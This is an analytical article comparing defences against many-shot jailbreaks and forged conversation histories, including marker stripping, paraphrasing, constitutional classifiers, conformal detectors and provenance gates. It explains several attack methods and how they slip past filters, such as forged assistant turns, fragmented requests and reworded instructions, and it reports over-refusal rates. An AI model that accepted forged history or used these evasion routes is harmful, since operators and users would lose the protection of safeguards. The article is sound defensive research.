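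At 205 harmful examples, the 20 refusals made up less than 9% of all the examples, so there may have been too few to counter the attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was minor at every length tested, even when the refusals outnumbered the harmful examples 20 to 8. Position may matter more. The refusals came first, which left the harmful examples closest to the final question, whereas the warning defence had a reminder at the end. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* fits this explanation, since its one safe example worked well at the end of the prompt. But Anil and colleagues did not test the opening and closing warnings separately, so their results don't show which one reduced the attacks.

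Adding more refusals might help, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical for a defence to grow with the length of the attack. If each pair of question and refusal took 100 tokens, matching 205 harmful examples would add 20,500 tokens to the prompt, which would cost about 16 cents per request at Fable 5.2's ordinary rate. An attacker could then add more examples, and the defender would have to pay for more refusals.

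### Stripping role markers from user text

A customer who can write only in the chat box may type the markers that the model's template uses, which gives a pasted transcript the same format as the real conversation. The server can delete those markers before it applies the template, which is called input sanitisation. This does not stop forged turns in a submitted conversation history, because the template adds genuine markers to them.

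An attacker who expects this can mark the speakers differently. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery tested how much weaker the attack becomes when it must use imitation markers. They ran 100 attacks on each of four sets of questions against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. Each attack contained up to 48 invented exchanges, or up to 28 in one set with longer texts. Three sets contained harmful requests. In the fourth, the questions were harmless and the invented assistant answered them with insults.

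The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the model on attacks followed by suitable replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table shows the share of replies judged inappropriate at the greatest length tested, averaged over the two judges.

| Question set | Original model, real markers | Original model, imitation markers | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, imitation markers |
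|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation alone almost eliminated the jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful requests. The insults largely persisted. As judges, Claude classified 73% of the replies as inappropriate and GPT-4 Turbo classified 54%. Imitation markers made no clear difference to the insults when the prompt contained only four examples.

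The insults are closer to the shop's problem than the harmful requests are. In both cases the question is ordinary and only the answer is wrong, so the question gives the model no reason to refuse. Removing the markers might therefore be less effective against a run of invented discounts than the first three rows suggest.

Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how quickly the inappropriate reply becomes more likely as examples accumulate. They express this as a slope, where a more negative value means a faster increase. With imitation markers, the slopes for the three harmful sets were −0.022, −0.003 and −0.007, all significantly flatter than with real markers. For the insults, the slope was −0.013 with both kinds of marker.

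This result partly conflicts with an earlier finding by Anil and colleagues that changing the labels barely changed the slope and, if anything, made the attack more effective. However, they tested this on insults, and on insults both studies found no change in the slope. Their results still differ on whether other labels make the attack stronger or weaker overall. The two studies also used different models, so stripping markers may help more with some models than with others.

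Fine-tuning cut the share of inappropriate replies to 4% or less on every set, and the slopes became −0.011, 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001. With imitation markers, they were −0.013, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.005. Combining fine-tuning with sanitisation generally made the inappropriate reply less likely than either did alone, but fine-tuning left few failures for sanitisation to prevent. The largest gain was on the third harmful set, where the share of inappropriate replies fell from 4% to 0.5%. A shop that can reach a model only through an ordinary API cannot use fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights.

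The short context window limits how well these results generalise. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on the first harmful set at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times Llama's window in this test but about 3% of a million-token window.

The usefulness tests all compared the fine-tuned model with the original, and none measured how much sanitisation reduces usefulness for honest users. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original. It did equally well at learning a number pattern from examples and on a standard test of conversation. In long ordinary chats, the judges preferred the original's style.

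The harm to legitimate users probably depends on what the server removes. Few people type a model's reserved markers, apart from developers who ask about chat templates or paste in raw logs. A developer who asks why a marker is in the wrong place would get a poor answer if the server had deleted it, so it would be better for the server to pass the marker on as ordinary characters with no special function. Removing everyday labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" would affect many more people. Without them, a model summarising a customer's old support chat might not be able to tell who offered a discount.

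### Rewording the whole message

The server can instead have a language model paraphrase the message, so that the main model never receives the customer's wording. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) cites Jain and colleagues' 2023 work, which used paraphrasing against attacks that add a string of meaningless characters to a harmful request. The paraphrase drops the string but keeps the request, which the main model will then probably refuse.

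A fabricated history is made of ordinary sentences, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve their meaning. If the customer pastes in a hundred invented discounts, the reworded version still contains a hundred discounts. A short summary, like compaction, removes the repetition but may keep the false claim. The paraphrasing model also has to read the attack, so the invented dialogue could mislead it too.

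Some indirect evidence suggests that rewording can help. Ye and colleagues' attack with invented reasoning succeeded far less often after they reworded it. But they knew which stylistic features to remove, and a general instruction to paraphrase might leave some in.

Two studies of defences against instructions planted in material that a model reads for its user also measured how paraphrasing affects performance on ordinary tasks. In the Gemini study, the researchers expected paraphrasing to lower the quality of responses to complicated or detailed prompts but saw no drop. The average quality score on harmless prompts was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. The researchers warned that a weaker paraphrasing model might miss details.

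*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) counted the tasks that AI agents failed. Paraphrasing reduced failures from 10 to 5 for Claude Haiku, from 45 to 23 for a Llama model and from 50 to 39 for a Gemini model. It eliminated refusals, which had made up 39 of Llama's 45 failures, but Llama's wrong answers rose from 6 to 22. Gemini's wrong answers rose from 19 to 28, while its very short, confused replies became less common. The models were attempting more tasks and getting some of them wrong, which may be worse than refusing in some uses, such as quoting prices for a shop.

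Combining defences did not always help. With both paraphrasing and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, Haiku failed 16 tasks, more than with either method alone or with no defence.

Good average scores can also hide damage to requests that depend on exact text, such as discount codes, order numbers, program code and letters to proofread. A paraphrase that changes a digit in a customer's order number may bring up someone else's order, and one that corrects the mistakes in a letter leaves the model none to find.

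Paraphrasing also delays the reply because, as the Gemini researchers point out, it has to finish before the main model can start. A classifier can run while the main model is writing, and the system can discard the reply if the classifier flags an attack. The delay from paraphrasing is longest for the long prompts used in many-shot attacks. Paraphrasing 51,200 tokens in full means writing roughly that many, which would take more than eight minutes at 100 tokens per second. A summary would be faster, but it would leave out more of what an honest user wanted the model to read.

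Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences with new experiments, that the delay can recur at each stage of an agent's work. They tested several defences that leave the weights unchanged, using nine jailbreaks and two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit varied greatly with the model and the attack, and the defences could substantially increase refusals and delay and make the model less useful. Mia, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure what a defence adds to a model's own resistance, because newer models already refuse many plain harmful requests. By that standard, the fall from 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0 is weak evidence of how much the same warning would add to a current model's resistance.

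Mia and colleagues also found that an agent's final reply could look safe even when its plans, memory or use of tools had already gone wrong. Anil and colleagues graded only written answers. If a shop assistant can issue refunds, a polite refusal doesn't help when it has already sent the refund.

### Rewriting that users cannot see

Users normally don't see how a server adds to or changes their prompts. This became a public dispute in June 2026, though over requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's account of the model's tests and safeguards. For these requests, Anthropic had added safeguards that would limit Claude's effectiveness without telling the user. The methods included prompt modification and changes inside the model. Anthropic expected the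 safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

This rewriting was meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers, not to stop jailbreaks or fabricated histories. It was also meant to make some answers less useful, whereas a warning or a paraphrase is meant to leave honest requests unharmed. The objections to secrecy still apply in part to warnings and paraphrases. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, argues that users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the feedback it had used to make earlier safeguards more precise. Safety researchers whose work resembled model development couldn't tell whether Claude was giving them its best answers, and some hesitated to use it.

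Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June and apologised, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would take over flagged requests, that users would see this each time, and that the API would return a reason. A reader who commented on the essay had already seen such a switch while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The output was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without the message.

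Anthropic originally chose invisible safeguards because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take time to build. The company said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. The essay similarly argues that automated attacks, which try many prompts and use each result to improve the next, are hard to carry out when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

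The argument for hiding the rewriting is weaker for fabricated histories. Someone who invents a promise of 40% off can see from the reply whether the discount went through, so hiding the rewriting conceals little from them. The rewriting is harder for an honest developer to detect, and they might spend hours looking for a fault in their own program because the server reworded a message that the model was supposed to repeat exactly. If every prompt gets the same warning, a line in the documentation is probably enough. A server that strips or rewords only some messages should tell the user each time, and ideally show the text that the model received.

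## How well do classifiers catch fabricated histories before the model answers?

The warning that cut attack success from 61% to 2% went into every prompt, even those that didn't look suspicious. A provider can instead use a classifier, here usually a language model trained to tell harmful text from harmless, to act only on conversations that look like attacks. In testing, Anthropic's latest classifiers rarely let through detailed help with weapons of mass destruction, and they block few ordinary requests. But Anthropic's papers give no separate figure for fabricated histories, and its classifiers check conversations for harm without checking whether they took place.

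### What a classifier can read

In the Context Compliance Attack, the forged assistant turn offers the forbidden material and the user's real message accepts it. In the furniture shop example, the attacker would invent an assistant turn offering 40% off, then reply "yes, please". A classifier that reads only the latest message would see just "yes, please", which many honest customers also write.

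A classifier that reads the whole conversation also receives the invented offer, but it has to judge assistant messages as strictly as the user's. Skipping assistant messages is safe only if the server stored or verified them, even though it would save the provider from paying to check its model's replies twice. On a stateless API, the most important sentence of the attack may be in an assistant message that the model never wrote.

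The classifier can also inspect the reply as the model writes it. This helps because a forger can invent every earlier turn but, apart from any prefill, can't write the new reply. If the reply contains instructions for making a nerve agent, an output classifier can stop it without access to the earlier turns. It does worse if an earlier turn has set up a code that makes the reply seem to be about something harmless. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation, which makes such codes easier to spot.

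In Microsoft's blog post on Russinovich and Salem's attack, Russinovich claims that input and output filters, such as those in the Azure cloud service, can help defend against it, but he gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for output filters, because the forbidden material has to appear in the reply. An input filter would help only if it also checked the invented assistant turn.

None of this helps the shop much, because a discount isn't harmful content. The shop could train a classifier to flag replies that grant 40% off, but a reply to a customer with a valid code looks the same as a reply to a forger, so the shop would still have to check the code.

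### Training a classifier from written rules

In January 2025 Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The training data come from language models:

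1. A model with no training to refuse writes requests that cover every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including long prompts and conversations of several turns.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier also learns what to leave alone.

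If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, which is faster than collecting examples by hand. The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The reply classifier scored the reply after every token and cut it off once the score passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

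An improved version was far more practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks seeking chemical-weapons information from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, a rise of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In about 1.2% of attempts, the classifier stopped the reply only after the model had revealed something harmful.

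The bounty hunters attacked the prototype, so their results don't directly show how well the version with few refusals resists determined human attackers. According to Anthropic's later summary, a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two ways around the older design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its reply. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worry that someone will find a version that weakens the model less.

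Their answer was an exchange classifier. It used a larger model to check replies than the older output classifier had, which made it 50% more expensive to run than the older pair, so they then looked for savings. In the final system, a probe (a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity) scores every exchange at almost no cost. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

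final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe doesn't change the model's weights, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run one. The furniture shop uses the model through an API, so it has to rely on the provider's probe.

Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

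| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

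The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of one or none.

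Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and the two systems in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. All of these rates are low, though, and some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks.

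No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system very likely has some too.

### Were fabricated histories among the tests?

Sharma and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking at least indirectly, drawing on the 2024 paper about it when they built their automated attacks. They noted that it was absent from the successful attacks in the bounty programme, but did not report how often it worked by itself. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention it among their tests.

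Neither paper reports a test of forged assistant turns. Attackers of the 2026 systems had API access, so they could presumably have written assistant messages, but the paper doesn't say whether anyone did. Some of the other tests also left out very long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut the examples to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with ordinary classifiers. That is enough for about a hundred invented exchanges of 200 tokens each, while a million-token window holds about 5,000.

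These classifiers probably catch most many-shot attacks that ask about weapons. Every invented exchange adds more of the material that the classifier has learned to recognise, so a longer attack should be easier to notice. The classifier then checks the reply as well. This reasoning doesn't apply to subjects the rules don't cover. A hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant insults people or gives away discounts contain nothing that a weapons classifier should flag.

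The classifier is a language model too, so a fabricated history could mislead it, as one misled the grader in OpenAI's experiment. Training a classifier on such histories should help, but only a direct test would show how much.

### A guarantee about missed attacks

Many jailbreaks work towards a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks fairly innocent. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a detector for these attacks that scores the conversation after every turn and ends it if the score falls below a threshold. The score can come from an existing classifier, from a measure of how unusual the latest turn is compared with harmless ones, or from both. The paper's main contribution is a way to set the threshold so that the system stops a chosen share of attacks before the user sees a harmful reply.

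Suppose an operator wants to stop 90% of attacks and has recordings of 60 past ones. The rule for n recorded attacks and a target share γ is:

attacks the threshold must stop in time ≥ γ × (n + 1)

Here that is 0.9 × 61 = 54.9, so the operator picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped 55 of the 60 attacks. The 61st is the next attack, which hasn't been seen yet. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land anywhere in a ranking of all 61 from easiest to hardest to stop. The chance that the threshold stops it is therefore at least 55 in 61, or just over 90%.

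The guarantee covers only missed attacks, so it holds however poor the underlying classifier is. Even a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. With a poor classifier, meeting the guarantee means more false positives.

The guarantee also depends on new attacks resembling the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. Attackers who learn how a detector works will try something else. When the researchers set the threshold using some types of attack and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

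The researchers had one language model attack another using 13 strategies, and those they list do not include fabricating a history. The target model wrote all the replies, so no assistant turn was forged. To extend the guarantee to forged turns, an operator would have to record attacks that use them and include those attacks when setting the threshold.

The table gives the share of attacks missed when each detector wrongly stops 5% of harmless conversations. The researchers instructed the model under attack to comply with the final request, so the results mostly reflect the detector rather than the model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3, a small classifier from Meta, appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without the earlier conversation.

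| Source of the attacks | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier | Llama Guard 3, latest turn only | Llama Guard 3, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 13.0% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| People | 47.2% | 56.2% | 68.5% | 69.7% |

Conf-Guard caught about 97% and 88% of the attacks written by language models, but only 53% of those written by people. The 53% figure matters most for an operator facing human attackers. On the human-written conversations, no version the researchers selected was guaranteed to stop more than 55% of attacks while keeping false positives to 5%.

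On the AI-written conversations, Conf-Guard could avoid all false positives, but it then missed 7.7% of GPT-4.1's attacks and 25% of Gemini's. The test had only 208 harmless conversations for each model, so a false-positive rate of up to about 1.4% could have gone unnoticed.

Across all the tests, including those in which it judged only the prompt, Llama Guard did worse with the history than without it in nine of twelve comparisons. Perhaps a run of harmless turns makes the last one look harmless too. Anthropic's exchange classifier did benefit from context, so supplying a long conversation probably helps only if the classifier is good at using it. A forged history is even harder to use well, because the attacker chooses the context.

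### Why most flags are false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. In a million conversations, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 legitimate conversations | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The classifier flags about 50 legitimate conversations for each attack it catches, and only about one flag in 54 is correct. The general formula, with p for the share of conversations that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, is:

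share of flags that are correct = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only one flag in 51 would be correct. Reducing false positives helps far more. A false positive rate of 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, would produce about 500 false flags, and roughly one flag in six would be correct. At the 5% rate used to compare Conf-Guard with other detectors, only about one flag in 520 would be correct, even with Conf-Guard's best result in the table.

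It also matters whether a false-positive rate applies to a whole conversation or to each exchange. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of exchanges, and its errors are independent, an honest conversation with 20 exchanges has almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag.

When 53 out of 54 flags are wrong, a flag is a poor reason to refuse someone, but it may be a good reason to check further. The shop could ask a flagged customer to re-enter their discount code, or pass the chat to a member of staff. Similarly, in Anthropic's two-stage system, the probe's flag only sends an exchange to the larger classifier, which clears about 99% of what it receives.

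### What a flag does to the user

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns an ordinary response marked as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories, which include cyberattacks, biology, development of competing AI models and attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning. A named category helps honest developers find out what went wrong, but attackers can also use it to see which classifier to work on.

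The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They should therefore also review pasted transcripts and forged turns. But an honest user can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote, for example by pasting in a harmful conversation to report it. The text can keep causing blocks as long as it stays in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message.

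Another model often answers flagged requests instead. For Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5 currently handles those about biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 handles those about cyberattacks. No other model answers attempts to extract reasoning. Claude's apps switch models automatically and tell the user, while API customers have to turn the feature on. After an API conversation switches models, later requests that allow a substitute go straight to the new model for about an hour.

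Switching models is a sensible response to an uncertain flag, since an honest user loses some quality but still gets an answer. It protects against misuse because the substitute is less capable in the dangerous field. However, the substitute still receives the fabricated history. Switching wouldn't protect the shop, because a weaker model can grant a discount just as easily.

The loss of quality can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that the safeguards lowered the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%, although those tasks may also have been harder.

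When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could offer the model for other work while it improved the classifier. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail more harmless uses that should be allowed, then retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model became much more useful to students and doctors, but Anthropic still did not consider it usable for professional drug development.

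Some users also pay for refusals, because on 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything. The charge applies to requests about biology, development of competing AI models and extraction of reasoning. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals over cyberattacks remain free unless the model has already begun to answer. If a substitute model answers a refused request that Anthropic charges for, the customer pays for both attempts but usually gets a credit for the cost of processing the conversation again.

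A classifier with "few false positives" may still block legitimate questions, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, and presumably counts those blocks as correct. A chemist developing a new drug can therefore pay for a refusal even when the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended.

The charge deters long attacks much more than short ones. It took 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in Anthropic's final system. On Fable 5.2, a refused many-shot prompt of 51,200 tokens costs 41 cents, so that many refusals would cost about $81,000. The same number would cost about $800 if each prompt were a forged history of 500 tokens.

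## How do the defences compare under the same test?

The one-paragraph warning tested on Claude 2.0 cut attack success by a factor of about 30, and Anthropic's trained classifiers of 2025 cut it by a factor of about 20. These results can't be used to rank the two defences, because the tests used different attacks on different models, and only the classifier test counted refusals of ordinary requests.

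Success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing and measure it accurately, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One study they examined reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but it scored the new attack on the best of 392 responses to each request and the older attack on only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

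The judge that marks the replies can also distort a comparison. If it recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then:

measured success rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured attack success rates are still 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for one model, but 76% and 16% for the other.

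Running every defence on one platform avoids most of these problems. *PIArena* (2026) does this for eight defences against prompt injection, and records both how often attacks succeed and how well the model still performs its task. Giovanny and colleagues published such a comparison for conversation histories, *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, in November 2026, and knew of no earlier one.

### One test for eight kinds of defence

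The study covers 3,249 sessions on three models. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes adopt false claims, so the researchers used them to measure how much each defence helped. GPT-5.4 Mini had adopted none in their earlier study, so they used it only to check detection and false alarms.

A typical session had 15 turns. After four truthful turns, the attack planted a false claim, such as that Kyoto is the legal capital of Japan. The attack succeeded if the model affirmed the claim. A DeepSeek model judged the replies. Two people who checked 440 of its judgements agreed with 97% and 95% of them.

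Giovanny and colleagues classify an attack by the part of the system that the attacker must be able to write to:

- Stored history: the record of earlier turns. In the furniture shop, a customer changes "4%" to "40%" in a saved reply.
- Supplied content: documents, search results and cited sources that accompany the current message. A customer presents a made-up price list as the shop's own.
- Current instruction: the message itself. A customer tells the assistant to treat a 40% discount as settled.

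A pasted transcript does not change the stored history, so it would count as content if it is made to look like evidence and as an instruction if it is made to look like an order.

The coverage theorem states that each check protects only the part it inspects. A digest covers the stored history but not the new message. A provenance check compares supplied documents with a register of expected sources and flags those with a missing or false record. It misses false claims from a genuine source, such as a price that someone altered on the supplier's own server.

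Much of this follows from the definitions, since an attack on stored history is one that needs a change to the record. The theorem is still useful because it lets a developer work out, before testing a check, which attacks it will miss.

### Can a filter catch every overriding instruction?

In what they call an informal proposition, Giovanny and colleagues claim that no mechanism outside the model can detect overriding instructions without false positives. They start from two prompts that differ in wording but affect the model identically. They argue that a filter that ignores the model can't tell the two apart, while a filter that takes the model into account has to run it on the suspect prompt, which exposes the filter to the same attack.

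Neither step seems right. A filter can separate the prompts because their wording differs, but it doesn't have to, since they have the same effect. Running the model on a suspect prompt is harmless if another program checks the reply before anyone sees it or acts on it. The argument doesn't show that this program must make mistakes, though it may.

A narrower version of the conclusion holds for a different reason. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves that if an agent receives the same information in two situations, but an action is right in only one of them, no policy can avoid both kinds of error. One false claim in Giovanny and colleagues' test was that 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct in Boolean algebra. A logic student and an attacker could send identical messages asking the model to assume this. A filter that blocks the message 80% of the time would wrongly stop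 80% of the students and miss 20% of the attackers. The two error rates on such messages add up to 100% whatever share the filter blocks.

The proof doesn't establish that every application has honest and dishonest claims with identical wording, and further verification can distinguish them. An honest and a dishonest claim about an agreed discount may read exactly alike, but the shop can look up the customer's order. The limit therefore applies to filters that have only the text, not to every defence a developer can build outside the model.

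Other impossibility proofs are more formal but less relevant to fabricated histories. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) hide a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that takes a set amount of computing to solve. The model has time to solve it and obey, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell that the prompt contains an instruction. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and on a model built to behave this way, whereas a fabricated conversation is usually in plain text that a filter can read. *LLM Censorship* (2023) relies on Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide what every program computes, but acknowledges that this may not always matter in practice.

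### What the test found

The table shows each defence's detection rate when the attack arrived and the share of harmless sessions it flagged. The last three rows are variants of a family that Giovanny and colleagues call gates.

| Defence | Edited history detected | Overriding instruction detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Signature on every change | 100% | 0% | 0% |
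| Digest checked against a ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| Sandwich (rule repeated after the text) | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Warning to ignore instructions in the text | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Known-answer check | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Refusal of anything that matches a pattern | Not tested | 100% | 40% |
| Channel separation | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
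| Refusal based on provenance | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

In a larger check, the plain digest detected 126 of 126 edits on each of two models and raised no alarm in 600 clean sessions. These results are expected mathematically, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The digest missed all 20 attacks in which the attacker could also replace the stored digest, and all 20 that put the false claim in the new message.

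The digest check detected every edited history but made little difference to the models' answers, because the models rarely adopted the false claim even without it. When the attack rewrote an earlier answer, the adoption rates were 0.1% for Gemini and 2.5% for GLM with no defence, and 0% and 2.7% after the digest check restored the original history. The customer's next question still contained the false claim, which the check could not remove.

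The other half of the 126 attacks attributed false reasoning to the model. In the published arithmetic example, the text inserted into the history is correct, and the false claim comes in the user's next message. The companion study by Giovanny and colleagues also places this attack in the current prompt. So about half of the detected edits may have been harmless in themselves.

Digests helped more in 35 cases of tampering with an AI agent's memory, which the researchers wrote following another group's published protocol. The plain digest cut adoption from 77% to 37%, and the digest with a ledger cut it to 29%.

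Provenance checks flagged all 60 forged source records and all 60 forged role markers, and none of the 120 genuine items. On ten sets of poisoned documents from earlier research, all the checks together cut adoption from 70% to zero because the documents had no provenance record. Digests alone didn't help against these documents.

The false-positive rates for the four classic defences in the middle of the table come from only 20 sessions each. The true rate for delimiters could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%, so the samples are too small to rank the four. Giovanny and colleagues attribute the false alarms to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary questions. But delimiters, sandwiching and warnings normally change the prompt without flagging anything, so these rates probably reflect the test's flagging rules more than the techniques.

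The known-answer check detects attacks by asking the model to repeat a secret word while reading suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses long documents, the check caught every attack but also flagged every harmless document in three tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés and summarising emails.

Flagging an instruction also does not stop a model from following it. The classic defences flagged every overriding instruction, but the models still abandoned their original task in 88% to 97% of those cases. Giovanny and colleagues describe all the digest-based and classic defences in this comparison as report-only, meaning they did not change the model's output.

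### Gates, rewording and fragments

Without a defence, an instruction posing as a system command led Gemini to adopt the false claim in 94% of turns and GLM in 84%. A gate that refused everything matching a pattern reduced adoption to 2.4%, but it also blocked about a third of ordinary turns and every harmless turn that resembled an instruction.

Channel separation removes the wrapper that makes text look like a command and passes on the rest as data. It reduced adoption to 0% on Gemini and 1.2% on GLM. The provenance gate rejects only supplied content that is presented as an instruction, and it reduced adoption to 0% on Gemini and 0.9% on GLM. Neither defence flagged any harmless sessions.

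These are very good results, but each gate faced only 40 harmless sessions. A gate that wrongly flagged 7% of such sessions would still make no errors in 40 about one time in twenty. The small difference between the gates on GLM is meaningless, since the judge recorded adoption in 2.7% and 5.5% of turns in two sets of sessions where nobody had planted a false claim.

The researchers then reworded the attack, removing the brackets and commanding language and stating the false claim as an accepted fact. In 20 sessions per condition on Gemini, adoption was 48.6% with no defence, 49.5% with channel separation and 47.7% with the provenance gate. Rewording cut adoption to about half of the original 94%, but it also made both defences useless, because they had been reacting to the form of the instruction rather than its channel or provenance.

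*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a similar weakness in three trained detectors. They gave near-zero risk scores (0.070, 0.005 and 0.003) to an innocently worded instruction hidden in a document. Giovanny and colleagues also tried a language model as a guard. It caught only 47% of the turns containing the original, undisguised attack and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless turns that resembled instructions.

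A gate that actually decides by source can avoid this problem. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) replayed 300 successful attacks on six models. A provenance gate blocked all 300, while four defences that alter the prompt blocked between 27% and 38%. The gate's decision didn't depend on the attacker's text, so rewording the attack could not affect it. But such a gate needs a trustworthy record of who supplied each piece of text, and a shop that accepts histories from the browser doesn't have one.

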